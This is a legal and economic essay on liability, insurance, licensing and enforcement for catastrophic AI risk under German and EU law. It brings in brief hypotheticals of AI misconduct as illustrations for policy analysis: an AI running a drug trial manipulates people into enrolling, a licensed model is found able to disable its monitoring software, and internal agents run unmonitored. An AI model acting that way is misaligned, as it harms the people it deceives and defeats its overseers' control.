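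Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a toxin, and the developer had skipped the weapons test that the AI Act requires. If the court treats that test as a mandatory safety requirement, it will presume that the model was defective. Skipping the test is not an offence that German prosecutors can charge, but it would be the victims' best evidence.

However, the new law leaves out a good deal:

- Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A hospital cannot claim for its ruined computers, nor a bank for stolen money.
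- A manufacturer is not liable for a model that it neither put on the EU market nor used there, so victims would have no claim if thieves took an unreleased model from a laboratory in California.
- A manufacturer escapes if the state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The last exception is the main difference from Weil's proposal. A developer could not use it after skipping a test that would have exposed the danger. But if no existing test would have found the danger, the victims would bear the loss, whereas Weil would make the developer pay.

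Many of the likely defendants are American. The German bill also makes the importer, or a representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU, liable in the manufacturer's place, but this helps only if the representative can pay. Countries are also implementing the directive at different times. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that five days before the deadline the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria implements the directive, a victim there cannot simply invoke it against a private company.

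Businesses must rely on national negligence law. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped them by providing for disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and a presumption that a proven fault caused the system's harmful behaviour. The EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). German courts already give victims some similar help. Since a 1968 case about a contaminated poultry vaccine, they have generally required a manufacturer to disprove its own fault once the victim has shown that a defective product caused the harm.

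### When the harm exceeds what the firm owns

Even under a perfect liability rule, a developer cannot pay more than it owns, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. If the developer in the running example, which has €50 billion of assets, causes €500 billion of harm, it pays at most a tenth and the victims or the state bear the rest.

Suppose skipping the weapons test raises the chance of such a disaster by one in a thousand. The expected harm to society is €500 million, more than the €300 million the developer gains, so the developer ought to run the test. But it expects to lose only a thousandth of €50 billion, or €50 million, so it skips the test.

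A developer that a disaster would bankrupt has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. Better containment might reduce the harm from €500 billion to €100 billion, but the developer would be bankrupt either way. The prospect of bankruptcy does slightly encourage spending on safety, because in a disaster the firm would lose that money to its victims anyway. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that economists consider this effect unimportant when the chance of harm is low.

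Trout doubts that the judgment-proof problem is the main distortion in the industry. Using figures from 2025, he found it very unlikely that a liability of $20 billion would bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft, though it could easily bankrupt a start-up. He also thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, because they believe they are in a race that will decide the future of humanity. If he is right, liability has less influence on the most ambitious developers than the formula implies.

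Compensation under German law can also fall far short of the harm. When somebody dies, the defendant pays for the funeral, any lost financial support to dependants and, since 2017, a sum for the grief of close relatives, for which courts start from about €10,000. If these payments averaged €200,000 per victim and 100,000 people died, the developer would owe €20 billion, which it could pay. A government that valued each life at €5 million would put the harm at €500 billion. Even if the developer paid everything it legally owed, it would therefore cover only 4 per cent of that harm.

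### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that nobody can sue over human extinction, or collect for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer and its insurers. He would make developers pay earlier, when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. The court would award ordinary compensation, plus punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took by releasing a system that would deceive people.

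How well this works depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. In the example, the developer's assets fall €450 billion short of the harm. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages of €450 million each would cover the gap. If there are only ten, each would have to be €45 billion, or nearly everything the developer owns. Weil himself says such damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks if near misses are that rare.

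Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledged this problem in an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarises his proposal. He would base the award on how much the precautions needed to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Courts would need a reliable estimate of that risk, and no one yet knows how to produce one.

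American courts would have to change two rules. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never calculated them from harm that did not happen. Weil expects these changes to require legislation.

The obstacles are greater in Germany. In 1992 the BGH refused to enforce the $400,000 of punitive damages in a Californian judgment against a man who had sexually abused a boy, although it let the victim collect his compensation. It held that punishment and deterrence are the state's role, not a private claimant's. German courts have softened this a little. After a magazine invented an interview with Princess Caroline of Monaco, the BGH ruled that damages must be high enough to discourage publishers from such violations, and a Hamburg court awarded her DM 180,000. But a payment of hundreds of millions for a disaster that never occurred would look like punishment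 to German judges. Weil also wants it to apply without proof of fault, and the constitution does not allow punishment without fault.

A German legislature could get much of the same effect by fining developers for near misses and keeping the money. It would have to define the offence and require at least negligence.

### Compulsory cover

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance before they train or release an advanced model, and the required coverage would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. A careful insurer could then stop a reckless developer by refusing to cover it, even if the developer's managers did not believe in the danger.

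Trout estimates that the most insurance any company can buy is about $20 billion. Added to the developer's own €50 billion, that would pay for roughly 14 per cent of a €500 billion disaster. Compulsory insurance is therefore useful mainly because the insurer can inspect the developer, set conditions and charge more for dangerous conduct before any harm occurs.

In the example, a higher premium alone would do little to deter the developer. If the insurer learned of the skipped test, it would add a thousandth of €20 billion, or about €20 million, plus a margin. The developer would still pay that for a gain of €300 million. To deter it, the insurer would have to refuse cover altogether, which would be much like revoking a licence if the developer may not operate without cover.

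Whether insurers would do this depends on how the market works. Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally one owned by the developers, covering only catastrophes. His model is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts each station's premium to the results. In a competitive market, insurers may cut prices to win customers and have little reason to pay for safety research that would also benefit their rivals. Ordinary policies also exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers would find it hard to price a danger nobody has yet seen. According to Trout, they have coped fairly well with risks they knew to be uncertain, such as nuclear accidents, but badly with those they had not thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

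### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), by the law student Ben Gil Friedman, proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay the full damages, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power and AI revenue. American states already use a similar system to protect the customers of failed insurance companies.

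He hopes that developers would then watch one another, share safety techniques and agree on audits. A developer might take less care if its rivals would pay, so he would normally require it to use up its own money first. He admits that the plan is useless if courts rarely find developers liable.

Suppose six developers have €50 billion each. Together they could pay €300 billion of the €500 billion, which is consistent with Weil's remark that joint liability raises the sum victims can collect by less than ten times. The developer that skips the test still expects to lose €50 million, because a disaster would have taken all its assets even without joint liability. Any improvement must come from the other five, whose combined expected loss is €250 million. They have good reason to stop the release, but they would need access to a competitor's test results, and competition authorities would scrutinise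 their discussions.

Germany has used something similar. Insurers would cover only about €256 million of the €2.5 billion that nuclear operators had to guarantee, so the big electricity companies agreed to back one another for the rest. There were only a few of these companies, all domestic and with similar reactors. AI developers are mostly American and Chinese, so a German statute would have trouble making them pay one another's debts.

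The table compares the remedies for the skipped test, assuming that courts award the full €500 billion and that each remedy works as its supporters intend.

| Rule | What the developer expects to lose by skipping the test | Does it outweigh the €300 million gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | €50 million | No |
| With €20 billion of compulsory insurance | About €70 million | Only if the insurer refuses cover |
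| With liability shared among six developers | €50 million, and its rivals €250 million | Only if the rivals intervene |
| With punitive damages, at 1,000 near misses per catastrophe | About €500 million | Yes |

The most effective remedy on paper is the one that German law rejects.

### Medicines and factories

Germany already has two statutes that combine strict liability with compulsory cover. The Medicines Act of 1976, passed after the thalidomide disaster, makes a drug company pay if its medicine kills or seriously injures a patient. Under section 84 the patient must show that the medicine, used as intended, does more harm than medical science considers acceptable, or that the information supplied with it was inadequate, but not that the company was careless. If the medicine was capable of causing the injury in the circumstances, the court presumes that it did, unless something else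 could equally have been the cause. The company must also disclose what it knows about side effects. It is liable even for dangers that nobody could have discovered at the time, so the Act is stricter than ordinary product liability.

Section 94 requires the company to have insurance or a bank guarantee before it sells the medicine, and selling without cover is a crime. A cap on liability makes this affordable. In 2002 parliament set the cap at €600,000 for each victim and €120 million for all the victims of one medicine. The insurers share the larger risks through a common pool.

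The ceiling also limits victims' compensation and the deterrent to companies. Victims can claim more under ordinary negligence law, but only if they prove fault. Payments to patients with haemophilia who caught HIV from blood products in the 1980s proved inadequate, and in 1995 parliament set up a fund of DM 250 million, mostly from public money. Weil criticises the American cap on nuclear liability on similar grounds, arguing that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate people and not to prevent accidents.

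The Medicines Act's liability ceiling of €120 million would be trivial for AI. The Act also assumes that patients use the product as intended, whereas a terrorist would misuse it. But a German legislature could easily copy its basic rule that a product can't be sold without liability cover.

The Environmental Liability Act of 1990 makes the operators of listed plants strictly liable for deaths, injuries and property damage caused through soil, air or water, up to €85 million for personal injury and another €85 million for property damage. If a plant was capable of causing the harm, the court presumes that it did. The presumption does not apply if the operator shows that it ran the plant properly, with no breakdown and no breach of its duties. A similar rule would suit AI, since a developer that had skipped a required test could not show that it had run its business properly.

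Section 19 requires operators of the most dangerous plants to hold insurance or a guarantee, and lets the authorities close a plant that has neither. The duty has never taken effect because no government has issued the regulation needed to set its details. Insurers did develop a voluntary policy for environmental damage in the early 1990s. A compulsory insurance law for AI should therefore itself set the amount of cover and the starting date. Otherwise, a government worried about a national AI champion could postpone the duty indefinitely.

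### Whether liability makes firms careful

Neither German statute offers a good test. The Medicines Act introduced strict liability alongside a much tougher system for approving medicines, so their effects are hard to separate. The Environmental Liability Act has produced few published judgments, which could mean that operators became more careful or that victims found the Act too weak to be worth using.

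Ringleb and Wiggins's *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) studied industries that exposed workers to dangerous substances as liability for long-term illness grew. It estimated that firms' efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. Large companies had an incentive to leave hazardous work to small ones that could go bankrupt when the claims arrived. Strict liability without compulsory insurance can therefore shift hazardous work to the firms least able to pay for the harm it causes.

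Compulsory insurance seems to counter the judgment-proof problem, in which firms with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause have less reason to prevent it. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examined a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to provide financial security against environmental damage. Small producers cut production and polluted less, while most large ones hardly changed. The judgment-proof theory predicts this difference, because the large producers already had enough to lose.

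The type of insurance also matters. Michigan stopped relying on a state fund to cover leaks from underground fuel tanks and left owners to buy private insurance, while Illinois kept its fund. Private insurers charged more for old and badly equipped tanks, and Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20 per cent relative to Illinois. Trout concludes from this and other studies that insurance tends to reduce catastrophic pollution but can make firms more careless about small, frequent leaks. He also expects liability for injuries to a firm's own customers to add little, because customers punish unsafe products anyway. Most victims of an engineered virus, however, would not be the developer's customers.

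The Texas producers needed cover for damage in the thousands or millions of dollars. Fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous, but an insurer of frontier AI would have no comparable record. Frontier training costs too much for a tiny shell company to do alone, so the shift to small firms is less likely at that stage than in the waste business. It is more likely after training, when a wealthy developer could leave the riskiest uses to small companies that adapt its published model, or put a dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets.

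The Future of Life Institute's bill deals with both by imposing five-year liability for published models and extending liability to controlling companies. German law normally protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts, so a German statute on AI would need an express exception. The statute would have to go further than the American bill, which exempts investors who stay out of daily management, because a developer could qualify for that exemption by letting its subsidiary's managers make the dangerous decisions.

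## The case for licences that can be withdrawn

An insurer that refuses to cover a dangerous developer acts much like a licensing authority, though it does so to protect its own money. Supporters of licensing want the state to hold that power. They argue that fines, prison sentences and damages come too late after a catastrophe, because they can't undo the deaths. They think a company should need permission to train or release a dangerous model, and should lose that permission if it is reckless.

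A licence would also expose some violations earlier. Under the EU's code of practice, officials may not notice that a developer skipped a test for weapons risks until the model is already public. If release required a licence, officials could see from the application that the test was missing. To release the model without the test, the developer would have to forge the results or sell the model illegally and openly to customers. Unlicensed use inside the company would still be easy to hide.

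### When regulation works better than liability

The economic case comes mostly from Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He lists four considerations that should decide between making firms pay for harm and regulating them beforehand: whether officials or firms know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

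For catastrophic risks from AI, there is a strong case for regulation over liability because developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. They may also escape a lawsuit, since investigators might never trace an engineered virus to the model that helped design it. Liability normally costs less to administer, because courts act only after harm has happened while inspectors must check everybody. But there are so few frontier developers that the cost of inspection hardly matters.

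The argument for liability is that a developer understands its own model better than any official does, and a firm that expects to pay for harm can act on that knowledge without first persuading a regulator. But officials sometimes know things the firm doesn't. An intelligence service may know that a terrorist group is looking for help with a pathogen, which makes a careless release more dangerous than the developer realises.

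Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the argument into algebra. Suppose a firm spends c on safety, and the chance of a disaster is r(c), which falls as c rises. If the disaster would do harm h, society wants the firm to choose the c that minimises

c + r(c) × h

A firm that faces only liability has a smaller sum in mind. It pays only if victims sue successfully, which happens with probability q, and it can't pay more than its assets, a. It therefore minimises

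c + r(c) × q × min(h, a)

Suppose a developer with €50 billion of assets risks a disaster costing €500 billion. If the victims have an even chance of tracing the disaster to its model, the developer expects to pay €25 billion when it happens. It will therefore take the precautions that would suit a €25 billion disaster, one-twentieth the size of the one it risks.

Regulation avoids this problem because a firm must meet the safety standard before it may operate. In the model, however, the regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is, so it has to set one standard suited to a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on safety and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation therefore does better than liability when firms have few assets compared with the harm they could cause, when victims rarely sue, or when firms pose similar risks.

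Shavell found that using both regulation and liability is generally best. The regulator can then set a somewhat lower standard, because the fear of being sued pushes riskier firms to exceed it. If that fear is weak enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. Which case applies to frontier AI depends on the harm. Liability does little to prevent a disaster costing €500 billion, but a developer could pay for one costing €1 billion, so a licensing law should leave victims free to sue.

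In the model, the regulator sets a single standard and firms obey it. In practice, a regulator with perhaps ten firms to supervise could examine each one instead. A real developer might also ignore the standard or lie, so a licence still needs inspectors and penalties.

### Factories, medicines and unreliable traders

German authorities do not need a criminal conviction to stop a business from operating. Under the Federal Immission Control Act, factories that could pollute the air or endanger their neighbours need a permit, which the authority must grant if the plant meets the legal requirements. The authority can attach any conditions needed to ensure that the plant meets them (Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, 2026).

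The operator must keep the plant up to the state of the art even after approval, as the City of Erlangen's *Immission control; issuing orders* (2026) explains, and the authority can issue new orders to enforce this. If the authority finds that the public lacks adequate protection, it should normally issue such an order, unless the order would be disproportionate.

The operator must report any change that could affect people or the environment at least a month before starting it. The authority then has a month to decide whether the change needs its own permit. If it doesn't reply in time, the operator may go ahead. This would be a poor rule for AI, since developers update their models often and an understaffed office would end up approving updates by missing the deadline.

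If the operator breaks a condition, the authority may close all or part of the plant until the operator complies, and must do so if the breach directly endangers human health. At plants where a major accident is possible, it must also stop operations for as long as the precautions against such accidents are clearly inadequate, and it may close the plant if the operator submits its safety reports late. None of these powers requires anyone to have been hurt or to be guilty of anything. Of the German rules, these are the closest to what a regulator would need when a developer runs powerful agents with no working way to stop them.

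The authority can also withdraw the permit altogether, for example because the operator has not met a condition, because new facts would justify refusing the permit today, or to prevent serious harm to the common good. It has one year to act after learning of the facts. Separately, it can bar an operator or plant manager whose past conduct shows that he can't be trusted to obey environmental law.

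Criminal law supports the permit system by punishing individuals. Under section 327 of the Penal Code (English text on the legal website Lewik), anyone who runs such a plant without a permit, or after the authority has prohibited it, commits a crime. If a chief executive does so, prosecutors can use section 30 OWiG to fine the company as well. The permit requirement therefore creates the underlying offence that is missing when an AI developer skips a test.

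Each drug normally needs approval before sale, and under section 13 of the Medicines Act the company that makes it also needs a manufacturing authorisation. The authority may refuse this authorisation only on grounds listed in the Act, such as unsuitable premises, unreliable managers or an inability to make and test the drug to current scientific standards. The company must also employ a "qualified person", usually a pharmacist with experience in drug testing, who certifies each batch before sale and has a personal legal duty to withhold a bad one. A licensing statute could put the executive who signs off on a model in roughly the same position.

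The authority must cancel an authorisation if it learns that a ground for refusal existed from the start, and must revoke or suspend it if one arises later. It can also provisionally halt production when the manufacturer fails to provide its test records. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator order a developer to stop because a record was missing, without having to prove why it was missing.

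Most German businesses, including AI developers, need no licence. But section 35 of the Trade Regulation Act requires the local authority to ban a trader who has proved unreliable, if the ban is necessary to protect the public or the staff. The courts call a trader unreliable if his conduct as a whole gives no assurance that he will run the business properly in future. He need not be at fault, and many bans rest only on unpaid taxes. The authority can extend the ban to other trades and to the managers personally, so a banned chief executive can't simply start another company. Anyone banned can normally apply to resume after a year.

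A German town could in principle use section 35 against a developer that repeatedly hid dangerous test results, but the official in charge would probably be used to dealing with restaurants and building firms, and would face one of the best-advised companies in the country. Section 35 also covers only businesses established in Germany, so a town could not use it against a Californian company that only sells access over the internet.

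### What the Commission can order without a licence

The AI Act lets a developer release a general-purpose model in Europe without asking permission, but the Commission can step in afterwards. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Commission's powers escalate. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

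Before using these powers, the Commission may open a structured dialogue in which the provider explains its testing and safeguards. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it sees no need for further action. EU competition law has a similar procedure, which lets companies settle without a finding that they broke the law. Binding commitments resemble the conditions of a permit, except that the developer proposes them.

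An order to withdraw a model could cost far more than a fine. Suppose the developer with a turnover of €20 billion makes a quarter of its sales in the EU. Six months off the market would cost it €2.5 billion in sales, so a 12 per cent chance of such an order would offset the €300 million gain from skipping the test. If the maximum fine were the only penalty, the chance of receiving it would have to be 50 per cent. But a provider that disobeys the order faces only another fine under the same ceiling.

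The Commission seems in no hurry to reach that stage. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, informal technical dialogues are the Commission's "first tool of choice" and would continue after its formal powers took effect in August 2026. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. It fined nobody in the first year, but Christoph thinks the proceedings made platforms take their duties more seriously. But the AI Office has fewer staff than the Digital Services Act team had, and he cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

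All these orders concern the EU market, so it is unclear whether they reach training and internal use. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties on models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Yet the same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

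A provider must notify the European Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, as the Commission confirms. If it later sells the model, its duties cover risks that arose during development. The Act therefore gives officials early warning, but it does not require a developer to get permission to start or continue a training run. A developer that never sells the model in Europe can argue that no duty applies.

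Internal use is harder to deal with, because a model that was never on the market cannot be withdrawn from it. If a developer in San Francisco ran an unmonitored agent on its own network, the Commission could threaten action against the developer's other products only if those products broke the rules. Even if it were ordered to leave the European market, the developer could keep using the same model in the United States.

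### Licensing the model or the company

Licensing would close some of these gaps by requiring developers to get permission in advance. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework with a licensing body that September. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

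*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a fuller version called "approval regulation". Developers would need the state's approval to train a model, release its files or offer access to it over the internet. The paper's examples are the American agencies that approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Before development began, a developer would have to present a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. It would then deal with the regulator at each later stage, much as a drug company does during clinical trials.

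*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that requiring a licence for AI models would satisfy the US First Amendment's protection of free speech, even if that protection covers the models, because an approval procedure gives developers enough legal safeguards. Germany's constitution protects the freedom to carry on a trade and the freedom of research, so a German licensing law would need clear conditions and a right to challenge a refusal in court.

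A regime that controlled only those three steps would not cover internal use. A developer with permission to train an agent could immediately use it on its own systems, because it would not be releasing or selling it. Legislators could make internal use a fourth controlled step, as some of the worst risks arise there.

They would also have to decide which models need a licence. Most proposals base this on the computing power used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that this works badly because some models improve when they get more time to think about a question, which a training threshold doesn't measure. SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. That year OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly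 fell below the threshold.

Counting the calculations is hard as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing power that produced artificial training data. If a licensed model discovers how to train its successor with fewer calculations, the more capable successor may need no licence. Companies would have good reason to stay just below the threshold, and officials would have to audit them to check whether they had.

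Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a certain amount. They do not propose a licence or take a position on how strict the rules should be, but a licensing law could use the same spending threshold. Such a law would cover risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging the safety systems or stealing a secret training method. Withdrawing the licence would put the whole company's future at stake, which makes the threat more frightening but the authority less willing to carry it out.

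A system based on the Medicines Act would require a developer to have both a company licence and separate approval for each major model. The licence would depend on the developer's security, its monitoring of internal agents and the reliability of its managers. Separate approvals would let the authority block one bad model without closing the firm. In Europe, this would require amending the AI Act, since a German licence for selling general-purpose models would probably conflict with the EU's common rules.

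### Objections to licensing

The usual complaint about licences is that they protect the companies that already have them. When Altman asked for a licensing agency, critics pointed out that OpenAI could afford the paperwork and its future rivals might not. A licence costing €20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the €20 billion developer's turnover but 10 per cent of the turnover of a start-up with €200 million in sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and each model costs them hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a spending threshold reduces this problem. But the law would then miss a small firm that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

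The complaint about knowledge is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress how little technical expertise governments have, and think the most important job of regulation for now is to find out what the risks are. Drug regulators can rely on clinical trials, which scientists have refined for decades, but nobody has an equally trusted way to show that a frontier model will not deceive its developer. Requiring the applicant to prove safety moves the work to the firm, but an official must still judge the proof, and one who can't will either approve every application or refuse them all.

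There is still a case for licensing, because officials can check some conditions without a deep understanding of the model. They can check whether a test took place, whether an outside team repeated it, and whether the developer's files are properly secured. A licence limited to such conditions would have stopped the developer from skipping the weapons test. It would do much less against a danger for which nobody has yet designed a test.

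Licences could also block useful research, particularly if developers need them before training, when nobody knows whether the model will be dangerous. University groups need capable models to study how to make them safer. German emissions law offers a partial answer, since it lets authorities issue a revocable permit for a plant used only for testing. An AI regulator could similarly let a laboratory train a model under strict containment, with no right to release it, and withdraw the permission at short notice.

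Delay would be the heaviest burden on developers. German authorities have six months to decide on a major change to an industrial plant. If every developer had to wait that long, none would gain a lead over its licensed rivals, and the wait might even slow the race that tempts them to skip tests. But a developer in a country without licences would gain six months on all of them. This is a reason to prefer EU licensing, because the EU can make foreign firms wait too before they sell in Europe, although it can't stop them from training or using the model elsewhere.

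### The permit shield

A neglected danger is that a licence can protect the company that holds it. German environmental criminal law mostly punishes people for breaking administrative rules, so an operator that keeps to its permit is normally safe from prosecution, even if the permit is out of date and the plant is doing serious damage. Petzsche and Bohn call this a permit shield and report the criticism that it gives permit holders no incentive to do better than their permits require.

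Civil law also protects a factory once its permit can no longer be legally challenged. Its neighbours can't use their ordinary property rights to have it closed. They can demand precautions, but only compensation if the precautions are technically impossible or too expensive.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) make a respectable case for such protection in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. Because courts make mistakes, firms can't be sure how a lawsuit will end, which can discourage them from doing useful things. If a regulator checks a firm in advance, they argue, it may be worth reducing or even removing the firm's liability for harm. This argument might suit a vaccine that benefits many people besides the buyer and that an expert agency has studied for years. It suits frontier AI much less, because courts would learn little from the regulator's approval about how dangerous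 the model was.

The EU's 2024 Environmental Crime Directive limits the protection a permit gives an operator in two ways. A permit no longer protects an operator that obtained it by fraud, corruption, extortion or coercion, and German law has had a similar rule since 1994. It also does not protect an operator if the permit is in manifest breach of the relevant substantive requirements, meaning a clear and considerable breach rather than a procedural error. This second exception could apply to an operator that relies on a badly outdated permit.

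The German reform bill that would raise corporate fines contains no express rule on manifest breaches. The government considers the general law on administrative decisions sufficient, since that law already treats permits with an obvious and particularly serious defect as void. Petzsche and Bohn doubt this, because administrative courts are reluctant to treat official decisions as void. They would write the exception into the statute but punish only people who knew for certain of the breach, since it is hard to blame someone for trusting an official permit. The directive covers environmental crimes, so an AI licensing law would need its own exceptions.

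Suppose such a law required a licence for each frontier model and listed the tests a developer must pass. Two months after a developer passes them and gets its licence, its engineers discover that the model can disable the software that monitors it, a danger the tests don't cover. If the law treats the licence as a complete defence, the developer can keep selling the model and tell any prosecutor that it has kept to the terms. It may even be safer legally than it would be without a licensing law, because without one, courts could ask whether a careful company would have stopped selling the model.

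Copying the emissions law without changes would make this worse. If an ordinance sets out the required precautions exhaustively, the authority can't order stricter ones until the government amends it. An authority that learned of the danger and did nothing for a year would lose the power to withdraw the permit on that ground. If it withdrew the permit because of new facts rather than a broken condition, it would owe compensation to an operator that had reasonably relied on the permit. For a model that cost €2 billion to train, the compensation could be large enough to make officials hesitate to withdraw the permit.

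Good drafting could avoid most of these problems. The licence should last for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and require the developer to keep up with the state of the art and report new dangers within days. Breaking either duty would breach the licence's conditions, so the state could withdraw it without paying compensation. The regulator should be able to suspend a model immediately, before any court review, and to reject a major update without facing a deadline. The law should say that a licence never prevents victims from suing, and that it is no defence for a developer that lied to get it or knew of a serious danger the regulator did not know about.

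## Does a criminal label deter more than an administrative fine?

Environmental law offers the most evidence on whether offenders fear a conviction more than an administrative fine, because European countries have long punished the same kinds of pollution in different ways, some through criminal law and some through administrative fines. Supporters of criminal liability believe that a conviction raises F in the condition p × F > b, mainly by damaging the offender's reputation. Supporters of administrative fines believe that agencies can impose them more often, which raises p.

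### Four systems of enforcement

*Criminal or administrative law to protect the environment?* (Faure and Svatikova, 2012) compares four jurisdictions. Until 2009, Flanders (the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium) and England and Wales relied largely on criminal law. Germany and the Netherlands also had environmental crimes, but agencies there could act without a prosecutor. German agencies could impose fines. Dutch agencies could not yet fine environmental violations, but they could order a polluter to stop and make it pay a set sum if it disobeyed.

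| Jurisdiction | Period | What the authorities did | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders | 1998–2004 | Prosecutors dismissed 64% of reported violations, settled 29% for a payment and took 7% to court | €5,000 in Ghent's courts in the 1990s, about €260 in settlements |
| England and Wales | 2000–2007 | The Environment Agency prosecuted about 3% of pollution incidents | £8,860 for a business |
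| Netherlands | 1999–2007 | Agencies took administrative action on 40% of violations and reported 24% to prosecutors | No figure |
| Germany | Study published in 1997 | Agencies imposed a fine in 53% of their cases and a warning in 8%. Prosecutors imposed a fine in 16% of theirs and brought charges in 8% | No figure, but higher in criminal cases |

Polluters in Flanders had little to fear from enforcement. The inspectorate was responsible for about 25,000 companies and visited roughly one in five each year. Assuming inspections always uncovered violations, a polluting company had a little over a 1 per cent chance of ending up in court that year. Faure and Svatikova put the expected fine at €50 to €61. This excludes settlements, which add little at €260 each.

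In England and Wales, the agency brought its own prosecutions and concentrated on the worst cases. About 1,200 of the roughly 28,000 pollution incidents a year were serious. One estimate is that the agency prosecuted 63 per cent of the serious ones, but this is probably too high, because it divides all prosecutions by the number of serious incidents, and some prosecutions may have concerned lesser ones. Courts sent about eight people a year to prison.

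The German figures look better for administrative fines, but agencies and prosecutors handled different cases. Agencies mostly handled minor breaches, often of a permit condition, which are easy to prove. Prosecutors handled actual pollution, where they had to show who caused it. Wolfram Lutterer and Hans Hoch, the criminologists who collected the German data, counted some noticeable reaction in 57 per cent of administrative cases and 49 per cent of criminal ones. This gap is much smaller than the gap in the shares that ended in a fine, partly because prosecutors often drop a case on condition that the suspect pays money.

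Faure and Svatikova warn that the data from the four jurisdictions are not comparable and do not show how many firms obeyed the law. They found no reliable records of violations and their consequences in any of the four, and the authorities seemed to be reporting less each year.

Some of the figures also favour the criminal systems. Serious pollution incidents in England and Wales fell from 1,854 in 2001 to 827 in 2007, while the number of prosecutions hardly changed. In Flanders, inspectors found 1,099 violations in 1998 and 605 in 2008, with about as many inspections. Faure and Svatikova think it would go too far to credit enforcement for the Flemish decline, since nobody knows how many violations the inspectors missed. In England and Wales, cleaner technology or the closure of old factories might explain the fall instead. The data show that prosecutors drop most environmental cases, but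 not that polluters behave better where agencies can impose fines.

### The argument from a fixed budget

Faure and Svatikova's case for administrative fines rests mostly on theory. Prosecutions are expensive because the standard of proof is high and the procedure is slow, so a prosecutor with a limited budget picks the gravest cases and drops the rest. If an agency can impose fines itself, it can deal cheaply with violations that deserve a penalty but not a trial.

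Suppose inspectors find 500 violations a year and the state has €1 million to spend on punishing them. A prosecution costs €20,000 and leads to a fine of €15,000. An administrative case costs €2,000 and leads to a fine of €4,500. The costs are invented, but the fines are close to the mid-2000s averages for companies in Ghent's criminal courts and Brussels' administrative system, respectively.

If the state only prosecutes, it can afford 50 cases, and a company that breaks the law and is found out has a one in ten chance of paying €15,000, which makes its expected fine €1,500. If the state splits the money equally between prosecutions and administrative fines, it can prosecute 25 companies and fine another 250. The expected fine doubles to €3,000, even though the typical fine is much smaller.

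The result changes if a conviction harms the company beyond the fine. In this example, prosecution alone deters better once the damage to the company's reputation exceeds €30,000, which is twice the fine. The argument therefore depends mainly on the size of that damage, but also on what each procedure costs, and Faure and Svatikova know of no empirical evidence on those costs.

Faure and Svatikova also discuss earlier Flemish research, which found that firms that had paid a penalty were more likely to break the law in the following period. They infer that these firms had expected a harsher penalty and learned how little a violation cost. Another possibility is that the firms that paid were already the worst offenders. If the inference is right, a low fine, whether administrative or criminal, could encourage violations by showing firms that the penalty is smaller than they had feared.

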